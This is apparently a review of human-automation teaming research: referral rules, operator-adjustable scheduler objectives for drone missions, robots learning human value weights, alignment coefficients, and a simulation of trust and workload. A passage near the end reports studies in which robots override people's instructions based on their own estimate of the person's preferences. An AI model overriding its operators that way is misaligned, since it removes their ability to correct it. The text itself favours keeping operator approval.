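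The total number of ignored prompts cannot show whether operators are overloaded, using good judgment, or distrustful of the scheduler. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would need to record what the operator was doing at each prompt, how much better the new plan was, and how much the operator trusted the scheduler at the time. Overloaded operators should skip prompts mostly when they are busy. Operators with good judgment should skip mostly the plans that offer little improvement, while distrustful ones should skip good and bad plans alike.

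### Choosing which decisions to refer

Asking less often saves the operator's time, but it treats all decisions alike. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed a method for choosing which decisions to refer to a person. The method accounts for people making more mistakes as their task load rises. They define task load as the number of cases referred to the person in a fixed period.

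Their software classifies objects on a radar screen as hostile or not. It first estimates the probability *p* that each object is hostile. It then calculates a referral index for each object:

referral index = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the person decides

The person's expected cost depends on *w*, the number of objects referred, because accuracy falls as *w* rises. For each possible *w*, the software picks the *w* objects with the highest indices and adds up those indices. It then chooses the *w* with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this method minimizes expected cost under their model.

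In their experiment, a false alarm cost 8 points and a missed hostile object cost 12. Suppose the software is completely unsure about an object, so *p* is 0.5. Its best choice is to call the object hostile, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 = 4. A person who correctly follows the experiment's decision rules catches 87% of hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 4.6% of the others. That person's expected cost is

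0.5 × 0.046 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.13 × 12 = 0.96

so the index is about 3. For an object with a *p* of 0.05, the software's cost is only 0.6 and the person's is 0.43, which gives an index of 0.17.

Now suppose a heavier load reduces the person's catch rate to 70% and raises the false alarm rate to 20% (figures invented for this example). The index for the uncertain object falls to 1.4, so the person should still take it. The index for the other object falls to −1.1, so the software should keep it.

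Kaza and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with load by giving 28 people two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. They then tested the new method on 15 other people, using 12 batches of 30 objects. Each participant worked on every batch twice, once with objects chosen by the new method and once with seven objects chosen at random, seven being the best fixed number according to the earlier accuracy measurements. After excluding one participant who had finished too few tasks, they found that the new method led to lower costs (p ≈ 10<sup>−12</sup>).

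Most of the gain probably came from choosing the right objects, because the operator's load was similar under both methods. The new method referred between 70 and 100 objects over its 12 rounds, and the random method referred 84. In simulations, a version that chose objects by their index but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full method. Kaza and colleagues suggest using that version where changes in load would tire or stress the operator.

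The accuracy measurements may be too high for slower workers. Kaza and colleagues discarded data from anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Heavy loads may well have affected these people most. The method also sets the load before each round from average accuracy, so it would not detect that a particular operator was getting tired or busy with something else.

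Applying the method to plan approval would be harder because the radar objects are independent of one another, whereas approving one plan changes which plans are possible next. The referral index also depends on how accurately the software estimates its own uncertainty. In the San Antonio case, the flight planner treated the weather forecast as certain, so a referral rule based on that forecast would have been unlikely to trigger a question to the pilot about the gap between the storms.

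## Matching the planner's goals to the operator's

Some participants in the 2010 experiment on prompts complained that the planner's priorities differed from their own. Changing how often the planner prompts for approval does not fix this, because every new plan still serves the wrong goals. One remedy is to let the operator tell the planner what to optimize, and another is to have the software infer the operator's goals from their choices. In tests of each method, people felt better about their work or the automation but did not perform measurably better overall.

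### Letting the operator set the objectives

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) added adjustable objectives to OPS-USERS, the simulator from the prompt experiments. Thirty students and researchers each flew two 20-minute missions under rules of engagement, orders setting their priorities and when they could attack. In one mission, they were told to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones, and these rules did not change. In the other, they received new rules every five minutes.

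| Minutes | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets. Tracking is low priority. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 5–10 | Search the south-east and south-west. Second priority: track known targets. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third priority: destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

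Ten people used each of three versions of the planner. The fixed version kept the original objective function, which rewarded plans for assigning many tasks, weighted by priority, and for keeping switching times short. The other two versions let the operator choose among five quantities:

- area coverage, which sent vehicles to unsearched ground and made them ignore the operator's search tasks and the targets they had already found
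- search and loiter tasks, the share of the operator's own tasks that the plan included
- target tracking, the share of known targets that the plan kept under watch
- hostile destruction, the share of eligible hostile targets that the plan would attack
- fuel efficiency, which made vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often.

The operator could select only one quantity at a time in the one-goal version, and any combination in the multi-goal version. A selected quantity had a weight of 1. An unselected quantity had a weight of 0.05, except for hostile destruction, which had a weight of 0 so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission. Clare and colleagues offered only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to the value they start from.

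Here is an invented example of how the weights change the ranking of plans. Plan A covers 80% of the unsearched area and tracks 20% of the known targets. Plan B covers 20% and tracks 80%. Plan C manages 60% of each. If the planner multiplies each share by its weight and adds the results, the scores are:

| Plan | Only area coverage selected | Only tracking selected | Both selected |
|---|---|---|---|
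| A | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.81 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.20 |

Plan A ranks above Plan B when the operator selects area coverage, but below it for tracking. Plan C ranks first only when the operator selects both goals. An operator whose version allows only one goal therefore has to switch back and forth between goals or edit the plan by hand to get a compromise.

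Even in the multi-goal version, operators could not tell the planner which goals mattered most. The rules at minute 10 ranked three goals, but the planner gave equal weight to every quantity the operator selected. Clare and colleagues suggest that later versions could let operators rank the quantities or rate each one as high, medium or low.

### What adjustable objectives changed

The averages below are for the mission with changing rules. They come from *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis on the same experiment.

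| Average | Fixed | One-goal | Multi-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Rating of own performance, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabeled | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Seconds to answer a question at 4 minutes | 21.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Seconds to answer a question at 18 minutes | 11.5 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
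| Utilization | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |

Over the two missions combined, operators with the multi-goal version were significantly more confident than either other group and rated their own performance higher, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. Their situation awareness also seemed better, judging by their answers to questions about the mission and by how well they used incoming intelligence to relabel unknown targets as hostile or friendly.

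The evidence on spare mental capacity is mixed. Operators with the multi-goal version answered both timed questions faster than those with the fixed version. But the groups did not differ significantly in how fast they created search tasks on request, in utilization or in how busy they said they were. In the mission with constant rules, no reaction time differed significantly.

A flaw in the interface makes some of these results harder to interpret. During the first ten minutes of the mission with changing rules, the fixed planner kept proposing to destroy hostile targets, which the rules forbade. To refuse, the operator had to click a button that also relabeled the target as unknown, and many operators never changed the label back. All ten operators with the fixed version clicked the button at least once, while the other operators clicked it only once in total. The extra work may partly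 explain the slow answers from the fixed-version group at four minutes, and the lost labels may have lowered their relabeling score. But this group also relabeled fewer targets correctly when the rules were constant (40%, compared with 63% and 65%), so the flaw cannot explain the whole difference.

Clare also counted about 36 statistical tests in the experiment and noted that few results would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. These include the higher ratings of confidence and performance with the multi-goal version than with the fixed one, but not the results on situation awareness.

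Operators with the one-goal version changed the objective function 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for the multi-goal version, and this difference would also remain significant after the correction. Four of the ten one-goal operators complained in writing that they could select only one quantity. The restriction had an advantage when the orders contained one clear goal. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing rules, the one-goal operators found 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.9 for the multi-goal version and 5.8 for the fixed version.

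But three of the ten one-goal operators destroyed a hostile target before the rules allowed it, and nobody else did. If the versions made no difference, three violations would all fall in the same group about 9% of the time. Clare suggests that these operators may have focused too narrowly on one objective, or that making so many changes gave them more chances to make mistakes. Poor training or interface design could also explain the violations.

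No measure of overall mission performance differed significantly between the three versions, but with ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Operators with the fixed version could also make up for its priorities by creating search tasks and trying out assignments. Whole-mission totals are also a poor guide to whether the planner served the operator's goals at each moment. For example, an operator who obeys the order to neglect tracking for five minutes may score worse on tracking time. The next section covers a later analysis of the same 60 missions.

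Choosing the weights did not give operators all the control they wanted. Over half of the participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. One multi-goal operator felt the need to "trick" the planner into doing things. Three of the 20 people with adjustable versions thought the planner favored some quantities over others, although it weighted all selected quantities equally. This can happen even when the software works correctly. If fuel efficiency varies only between 0.70 and 0.75 from plan to plan while tracking varies between 0.2 and 0.8, tracking will usually determine the ranking.

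### Learning the operator's weights

Setting weights takes attention, and people may find it hard to put what they want into numbers. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot learn the weights instead. Their participants made each decision themselves, with advice from the robot, rather than supervising a scheduler.

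In the simulation, a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and the robot recommends either sending in an armored vehicle first or going straight in. Sending the vehicle takes about 15 seconds. Meeting a gunman without it costs 5 points of health. The robot scores each option as

reward = −*w* × health lost − (1 − *w*) × time lost

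where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. A person who cares mainly about the soldier's health has a high *w*, and one who cares mainly about speed has a low *w*.

The robot learns *w* by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backward from a person's choices to the goals that would explain them. It uses a simple model of how people respond to advice. With a probability equal to their trust, *t*, they follow the advice without further thought. Otherwise they decide for themselves, usually in favor of the option that is better by their own weights. If *q* is the chance that they would have picked the recommended option on their own, then

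chance of following = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

chance of refusing = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose people are either health-minded or time-minded, and the robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. It recommends going straight in. On their own, health-minded people would go straight in 10% of the time and time-minded people 90% of the time (numbers invented for this example). If trust is 0.5, a health-minded person refuses with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a time-minded person with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A refusal therefore raises the probability that the person is health-minded from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

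If the person follows the advice, the probability falls only to 37%, because health-minded people often follow it out of trust. With trust at 0.9, it falls only to 48%. The robot therefore learns little about a highly trusting person's goals when they agree, and if its weights are wrong, it may learn slowly from someone who rarely refuses. The actual software does the same but keeps a probability for every value of *w* between 0 and 1 and uses the average as its estimate.

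Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. The fixed version kept its own weights and assumed the person shared them. The second version learned the person's weights to predict their trust and behavior, but still based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive version learned the person's weights and adopted them. Each participant completed one mission with each version.

The team ran this comparison twice, with different starting weights. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started from an average based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, with 24 different students, the robot started with every value of *w* equally likely. The fixed weights in that experiment came from the same starting point, as the team explains in an earlier report with 12 participants, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*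 (2023).

| Average | Informed start, fixed | Informed start, adaptive | Uninformed start, fixed | Uninformed start, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | 73 | 72 | 42 | 65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 31 |
| Team performance, from 0 to 100 | 61 | 56 | 46 | 52 |

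When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting to each person made almost no difference. The only significant effect was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the fixed one. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

When the robot started without a good estimate, the adaptive version led to significantly higher trust, more agreement and a greater intention to rely on it. Workload differed significantly between the versions and was lowest with the adaptive one. Participants also found it less frustrating and thought they performed better with it. The version that learned the person's weights without adopting them did about as badly as the fixed version, so the benefit came from changing the advice.

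The fixed robot in the second experiment was easy to improve on. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a chapter on the same project, explains that with equal weights in the computer simulation, going in without the vehicle always had the lower expected cost. Using the vehicle always took 10 units of time, while going in without it lost 10 units of health only if there was a threat. In the experiment, 23 of the 40 sites contained threats and most people cared more about health, so the advice of a robot with equal weights probably struck them as reckless. The fixed robot with a good starting estimate earned at least as much trust (73) as the adaptive robot without one (65). Different groups of people rated the two robots, but the comparison suggests that designers should collect data on typical users before they build software that adapts to each one.

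Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the researchers scored it by the preferences each participant had stated before the mission. Participants could see the drone's threat estimate and the search times, and they made similar decisions whatever the robot recommended. Adapting the robot mainly made it recommend what they would have done anyway. Adaptation can spare people the effort of rejecting bad advice, but it improves decisions only if the robot also provides information they lack.

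### Where matching goals matters most

Misalignment should do more harm when mistakes have serious consequences. In the chapter's simulation, mismatched weights lowered trust when 70% of sites were likely to contain a threat, but had much less effect at 30%. The simulated people followed the same model that the robot used to learn about them, so this result shows what the model implies and still needs testing with real people. The experiment with 24 students covered only a high level of threat.

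Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested 16 professional air traffic controllers with software that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, according to the aerospace magazine Leonardo Times. Controllers accepted suggestions that matched their own strategy more often and responded to them faster. In a later study with nine trainees, *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), the trainees also accepted matching suggestions more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

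Two newer studies look at software that models the person it works with. One, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with a robot that modeled their attitude to risk either correctly or incorrectly. In simulated trials, the robot's behavior surprised its partner more when its model was wrong.

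The other, *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), tested learned automation in a NASA computer test in which people handle several tasks at once. Ratings suggested that automation based on users' patterns reduced mental demands, especially when stress was low, but that a fine-tuned version may have added strain under pressure. The paper describes a tension between personalization and predictability, which fits the finding that people intended to rely less on Bhat's adaptive robot when there was little left to learn.

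Learned weights are harder to keep accurate when the operator's goals change suddenly. An operator with the multi-goal planner can respond to new orders by selecting a different box. Learning software has to infer the change from the operator's choices, and a method that counts all past choices equally will adapt slowly. In the example with two kinds of people, it takes five equally strong refusals in the other direction to cancel five that point to a health-minded person. Counting recent choices more heavily would speed this up, but would also make the software react more to slips. A combined design could learn the weights at first, then show them to the operator and let the operator correct them.

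### When the operator's goals are mistaken

A planner that matches the operator's goals perfectly will also copy the operator's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, six people planned drone missions with software that scored plans on target value, risk, missile use, distance and time. They were told to maximize target value and minimize mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version that did not let people change the weights on these factors. But participants rated the version that gave them the most control highest, and trusted its solutions more.

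Judged by their instructions, participants made good plans worse. But they said afterwards that they had set their own limits on risk and considered more than value and time. In a real mission, a plan that ignored risk to gain a few minutes might be the worse one. Without an agreed limit on acceptable risk, the experiment cannot show which plans were better.

Operators also serve other people's goals. In the experiment with changing rules, the orders came from a command center. The three operators who attacked too early were all using the one-goal version, which let them choose the planner's top priority. If an operator has forgotten or misread an order, matching the planner to that operator's goals makes it easier to violate the order. The organization could guard against this by limiting how far operators can adjust the planner's priorities. The one-goal and multi-goal versions had a weak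 form of this protection, because they planned attacks only if the operator had selected hostile destruction.

Inferred goals can be wrong even when the operator's real goals are sound, because the operator's choices also depend on beliefs about the situation. Someone who refuses to go straight into a building may care a lot about health, or may think the drone has underestimated the threat. Bhat's robot had information about likely threats that participants lacked, so some disagreements may have come from different beliefs about the danger. The learning method would have attributed those disagreements to different values. In the flood example, an operator who keeps sending drones to the levee because of a radio report might teach the planner that levees always matter more than roofs.

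In earlier simulations, some air traffic controllers rejected their own previous solutions when they believed that software had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin and colleagues ran further simulations with 14 controllers to study three possible causes: controllers may solve the same problem differently on different days, they may be biased against advice from software, or the display may affect what they accept. If controllers are inconsistent, software that copies their past choices will not always match their current ones. If they are biased against software, matching its goals more closely to theirs will not fully solve the problem.

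Software can treat an instruction as evidence of what a person wants, without always following it literally. Bhat and colleagues cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot served an imperfectly rational person better by acting on its estimate of their preferences than by obeying every order. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which a robot could override people's preferences. Human-robot teams performed better when the robot adapted to how cooperative the person was than when it simply obeyed. But if the robot's estimate is wrong, it may override a person who was right. That risk is a strong reason to keep requiring the operator's approval for weapon launches or rescues, even if overriding would help on average.

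Full alignment can even lower trust. In the team's simulation, an extremely cautious person paired with an equally cautious robot came to trust it little. The robot chose what was best on average, but the person judged it by the outcome at each site. When threats were rare, the robot kept sending in the vehicle and usually found nothing, so it seemed too cautious. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise between the robot's weights and the person's when the person is extremely risk-averse.

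### How to measure goal alignment

Most of these experiments did not measure alignment directly. Satisfaction with the plans is an unreliable substitute, because people can dislike a plan that serves their goals if they do not understand it. The number of recommendations a person follows is also ambiguous. People may follow advice because it matches their goals or because they trust it too much.

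A more direct measure is to compare the planner's rankings with the operator's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person looks at pairs of outcomes and picks the better one in each pair, and the objective function scores the same pairs. If there are no ties,

alignment = (pairs on which they agree − pairs on which they disagree) / total pairs

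The coefficient ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). In the earlier example, the operator might prefer Plan C to Plan A, C to B, and B to A. With only area coverage selected, the planner ranks the plans A, C, B, which matches the operator's preferences on one pair out of three, so the coefficient is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. With only tracking selected, the coefficient is 0.33. With both selected, A and B tie, and the full formula, which adjusts for ties, gives 0.82.

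Showing people this coefficient helps them choose better objectives. In the 2025 study, participants picked the better of two reward functions 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% without it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then gave 11 specialists the harder task of setting eight weights to match an expert's preferences in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which software learns to land a craft between two flags.

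Six of the specialists saw the coefficient after every change, and five did not. Software trained with the first group's final weights landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The first group also reported 30% less workload. With so few people, the size of these effects is uncertain. Even with the coefficient, the specialists changed the weights 44 times on average, which would be far too many for an operator in the middle of a mission. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a method that learns the weights from a person's choices between pairs.

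An operator could compare pairs of plans before a mission, and the software could repeat a few comparisons when the orders change. Some pairs need to involve conflicting goals, because when one plan is better in every way, almost any weights will lead to the same choice as the operator's. Bhat and colleagues mention a related idea by Brown, Schneider and Niekum, a "driver's test" for checking whether a robot's values match a person's.

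A single number can also hide why the planner and the operator disagree. In work that the 2025 review describes, Sanneman and Shah analyzed measures of alignment and found two factors, which they called "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". As the names suggest, the first concerns whether person and machine base their decisions on the same things, and the second whether they would act in the same way. A flood planner whose model omits levees could choose the same plans as the operator for days, and so appear well aligned by its actions, until a levee cracked. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would not reveal the omission either, unless one of the pairs included a cracked levee.

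## A simulation that links trust, workload and performance

The experiments so far mostly compare averages over whole missions, so they can't show how trust and workload affect each other from minute to minute. Clare built the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model to simulate these effects. It simulates one operator working with the OPS-USERS scheduler for 20 minutes, and recalculates trust, workload, interventions and area searched eight times per simulated second. Designers could use such a model to test changes to software or training before paying for an experiment with people.

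### What the best searchers did differently

Clare first grouped the 60 missions from the experiment on adjustable objectives by how much of the map the vehicles had searched by the end.

| Average | Low performers (26 missions) | All 60 missions | High performers (11 missions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 53.2% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| Search tasks created per two minutes | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
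| Seconds spent on each replan | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

High performers also replanned more often than low performers, but the two groups' utilization did not differ significantly. High performers were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans (p = .007). Participants had not been asked about trust, so Clare used satisfaction as a proxy and concluded that high performers trusted the scheduler less. On this interpretation, they understood that its search was shortsighted and compensated by sending vehicles to neglected parts of the map. Clare hypothesized that performance improves if operators start with a suitable level of trust or get feedback that helps them reach it quickly.

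The data also fit other explanations. Participants rated their satisfaction after the mission, so intervening may have caused the dissatisfaction. Someone who creates many search tasks has more chances to see the scheduler leave one out. People who judge plans quickly also have more time to create search tasks, whatever their level of trust.

"High performer" means only that the vehicles searched a lot of ground. The high and low groups did not differ significantly in how many targets they found. When Clare regrouped the missions by targets found, the best and worst groups did not differ significantly in how they intervened. Each participant completed two missions, and covering ground was the top priority only in the first five minutes of one of them. Clare measured performance by area searched because it changes continuously, operators can see it on the map, and earlier work had shown that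 they can improve it.

### How the model calculates the area searched

To find out what the scheduler could do by itself, Clare ran a mission with a "perfectly obedient" operator like the one in the prompt experiment. The vehicles searched 56.2% of the map.

The model divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates how fast the vehicles reach new ones:

new cells per second = share of cells still unsearched × (2.9 + *h*)

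The 2.9 is the scheduler's own search speed in cells per second, and *h* is the amount that the operator adds or takes away. The rate falls as the mission goes on because the vehicles increasingly pass over ground they have already searched. If the total speed, *v* = 2.9 + *h*, stays constant for the 1,200 seconds of a mission, then

area searched = 1 − exp(−1200 × *v* / 4150)

For *v* = 2.9, the exponent is −0.84 and the area searched is about 57%. The table compares the formula's results with those from the missions, using the speeds Clare estimated for each group.

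| Group | Speed (*v*) | Operator's contribution (*h*) | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 2.9 | 0 | 57% | 56.2% |
| Low performers | 2.4 | −0.5 | 50% | 53.2% |
| All missions | 3.6 | 0.7 | 65% | 61.7% |
| High performers | 4.9 | 2.0 | 76% | 76.6% |

Clare chose each speed to fit that group's results, so the close match is not a successful prediction. The negative contribution of low performers is also uncertain. It rests on a difference of three percentage points from a single mission without interventions, and another such mission might have gone better or worse.

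### The trust loop

The model contains three feedback loops. In the first, a slow search lowers the operator's trust, so the operator creates more search tasks and the search speeds up again. The settings below are for the average of all 60 missions, with percentages written as fractions.

The simulated operator notices changes in the search rate after a delay of about 150 seconds, and compares the perceived rate with an expected one:

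gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate

The gap determines how capable the scheduler seems:

perceived capability = 1 / (1 + exp(12 × (gap − 0.13)))

When the search is exactly as fast as expected, perceived capability is 83%. It falls to 50% when the search is 13% slower than expected and to 12% when it is 30% slower. Clare chose this S-shaped curve because earlier research suggested that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level.

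Trust then moves gradually toward perceived capability:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / 410

If trust is 88% and perceived capability drops to 12% and stays there, trust falls to 40% after 410 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. Trust would change faster if the simulation used a value smaller than 410.

Trust determines how often the operator intervenes:

search tasks per two minutes = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + exp(8 × (trust − 0.25)))

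An operator with 88% trust creates about 1.9 search tasks every two minutes, while one with 25% trust creates about 5. The evidence for this link is a moderate negative correlation (−0.39) between satisfaction and the number of search tasks in the 60 missions.

Finally, the search tasks change the search speed:

*h* before any overload = −1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−2.4 × (search tasks − 2.85)))

The operator's contribution is positive above about 2.6 search tasks per two minutes, and levels off near 2 cells per second above about five.

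This last equation does not match the result of the mission without interventions. With no search tasks, it gives an *h* of −1 and so a search speed of 1.9, which would cover only 42% of the map instead of the 56.2% observed. This case never arises in the simulation, because the simulated operator always creates at least 1.9 search tasks per two minutes. But the mismatch suggests that the curve, which Clare based on the averages of the three groups of missions, reflects more than the effect of search tasks. Low performers may also have slowed the search in other ways, for example by taking longer over each plan.

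### The expectations loop

The operator's expectations also adapt to what the operator sees:

change in expected rate per second = (perceived rate − expected rate) / 190

This loop is self-reinforcing. If the search stays slow, the operator comes to expect a slow search, so the gap closes and trust recovers. The operator then creates fewer search tasks, which slows the search further. If the search rate held steady, the gap would eventually disappear and trust would settle at 83%, however poor the rate was. The loop can also work in the other direction, because an operator who gets used to a fast search will intervene more to keep it fast.

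### The overload loop

The model measures workload by utilization, which it calculates as

utilization = (search tasks × 2.8 + replans × 6.5) / 120 + other work

Creating a search task takes 2.8 seconds and replanning takes 6.5 seconds. The operator replans 1.1 times for each search task, because a new task has to go into a schedule. Other work (identifying targets, approving attacks and handling messages) takes up 30% of the operator's time at the start and declines steadily to 6% at the end.

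An operator who creates 4 search tasks in two minutes spends 11.2 seconds creating them and 28.6 seconds on 4.4 replans, for a total of 39.8 seconds, or 33% of the time. Other work raises utilization to 63% at the start of the mission. At the ten-minute mark, other work takes only 18% of the time, so the same number of search tasks gives a utilization of 51%.

Above 70% utilization, the operator's contribution shrinks rapidly. The model multiplies *h* by 0.9 at 75% utilization, by 0.7 at 80%, by 0.4 at 85% and by 0.1 at 90%. At 100%, the operator contributes nothing. The 70% threshold is the usual rule of thumb, but the steepness of the decline is an assumption.

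Overload can therefore make itself worse, as in the flood example, where a slower search lowers trust, which leads to more interventions and more work. Clare demonstrated this with two simulated missions that differed only in the amount of other work. Utilization stayed near 50% in one and above 75% in the other. The overloaded operator created more and more search tasks but ended up with less of the map searched, because from about 150 seconds onward the harm from overload outweighed the benefit of the extra tasks.

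The difference in area was modest, partly because overload in the model can at worst reduce *h* to zero, which leaves the scheduler searching at its own speed. A real overloaded operator might send vehicles to the wrong places and do worse than no operator. Clare lists this as a question for future research.

The spiral also depends on people intervening more when they are overloaded. Comments from participants in a later experiment suggested instead that people under high workload tend to rely on the automation to save effort. That would slow or stop the spiral, but the model does not include this effect of workload on reliance.

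### Why the best initial trust is 25–50%

The equations show why both very high and very low trust slow the search. The table applies them to the first moments of a mission, for operators with six levels of trust.

| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Utilization | Operator's contribution (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 46% | −0.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 52% | 0.1 |
| 35% | 3.8 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 71% | 1.9 |
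| 15% | 6.1 | 81% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 88% | 0.5 |

Operators with high trust rarely correct the scheduler's shortsighted search. Those with very low trust correct it often, but they are too busy for the corrections to help much. Clare simulated whole missions with every initial trust level from 0% to 100%, and the vehicles searched the most ground when trust started between 25% and 50%.

The range extends to 50% because trust falls during the mission, even though the contribution at that level is only 0.1 at first. The average simulated operator expects the vehicles to search 9.8 cells per second, but they start at about three. Trust that starts at 50% therefore drops to around 25% in roughly five minutes. By then the operator also has less other work, so can intervene more often without becoming overloaded.

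This range applies to one scheduler with a known weakness that operators can correct by creating search tasks. If the scheduler searched almost perfectly, interventions would add little, and the best level of trust would be higher. Clare also simulated a scheduler that needs time to settle after each intervention, as some software for robot swarms does. With that scheduler, the area searched dropped sharply when initial trust was below 50%.

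Clare says that a trust level of 25–50% has no practical meaning, and suggests looking at the number of interventions instead. The best range of trust corresponds to 3.5 to 5.5 interventions per two minutes. Clare considers this consistent with the prompt experiments, where prompts every 30 to 45 seconds worked best. But those intervals amount to 2.7 to 4 prompts per two minutes, so the two ranges barely overlap.

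The best intervention rate also varies with how much work an operator can handle. In simulations where overload began at 50% utilization, the best rate was 4.5 search tasks per two minutes, compared with 6 when it began at 90%. The area searched differed little between the two rates, so a designer may not need to tailor the rate closely to each operator.

A limit on workload can conflict with the best level of trust. In one set of Clare's simulations, keeping half of operators below 70% utilization for the entire mission required an initial trust of 80–100%. Operators with that much trust would do too little to correct the search. Giving them fewer messages and targets would ease the conflict by leaving them more time to intervene.

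### How well the model fits the data

Clare compared the simulation with the 60 missions and with an earlier, busier experiment by Clare and Cummings (2011). In that experiment, 31 other people flew 10-minute missions with prompts to replan every 30 or 45 seconds. The vehicles moved five times as fast, and there were twice as many targets. The table shows R², the share of the variation over time that the simulation accounts for.

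| Measure | All 60 missions | Low performers | High performers | 30-second prompts | 45-second prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Utilization | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Search tasks | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Replans | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The high R² values for area searched provide little evidence about how well the model represents trust or workload. Area rises quickly at first and then levels off in every mission, so any reasonable curve of that shape will fit well. With trust and workload switched off, the model reached an R² of 0.99 for the mission without interventions.

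Utilization is a better test, and the simulation fit it moderately well. Clare attributes most of the error to the assumption that other work declines linearly. An older simulation by Nehme, which treats the operator as a queue and leaves out trust, came closer to the average utilization with 30-second prompts.

Although the values for replanning are near zero, the simulated rate was typically within about 13% of the real one in the 60 missions. The model gets the amount of replanning roughly right but not how it rises and falls. In the busier experiment, Clare set the replanning rate to a constant, which cannot account for any variation over time.

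The busier experiment was meant to support the overload loop. When prompted every 30 seconds, operators spent almost the whole mission above 70% utilization, but performance did not differ significantly between the two prompt intervals. Clare takes this as evidence that overload cancelled the benefit of extra interventions, but elsewhere cites the same experiment as evidence that rapid replanning can lower performance.

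The simulation, however, would have shown almost no difference between the intervals whether or not overload mattered, because the operator could barely change the search speed. The scheduler's own speed was 30 cells per second, and the operator could lower it by at most 1 or raise it by at most 2. The vehicles would search 98.5% of the map in ten minutes with the worst possible operator and 99.0% with the best, according to the constant-speed formula.

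Clare also adapted the model to data from search-and-rescue robots, and later tested some of its predictions by changing people's trust before a mission.

### What the fitted settings show

Some of the model's settings describe the operator's mind, and Clare could not measure these directly in the 60 missions. Instead, Clare used a computer to find the values that best reproduced the area searched, utilization, search tasks and replans.

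| Setting | All 60 missions | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 88% | 91% | 26% |
| Seconds that govern how fast trust changes | 410 | 445 | 60 |
| Expected search rate at the start, in cells per second | 9.8 | 4.0 | 6.25 |
| Delay in noticing changes, in seconds | 150 | 220 | 210 |

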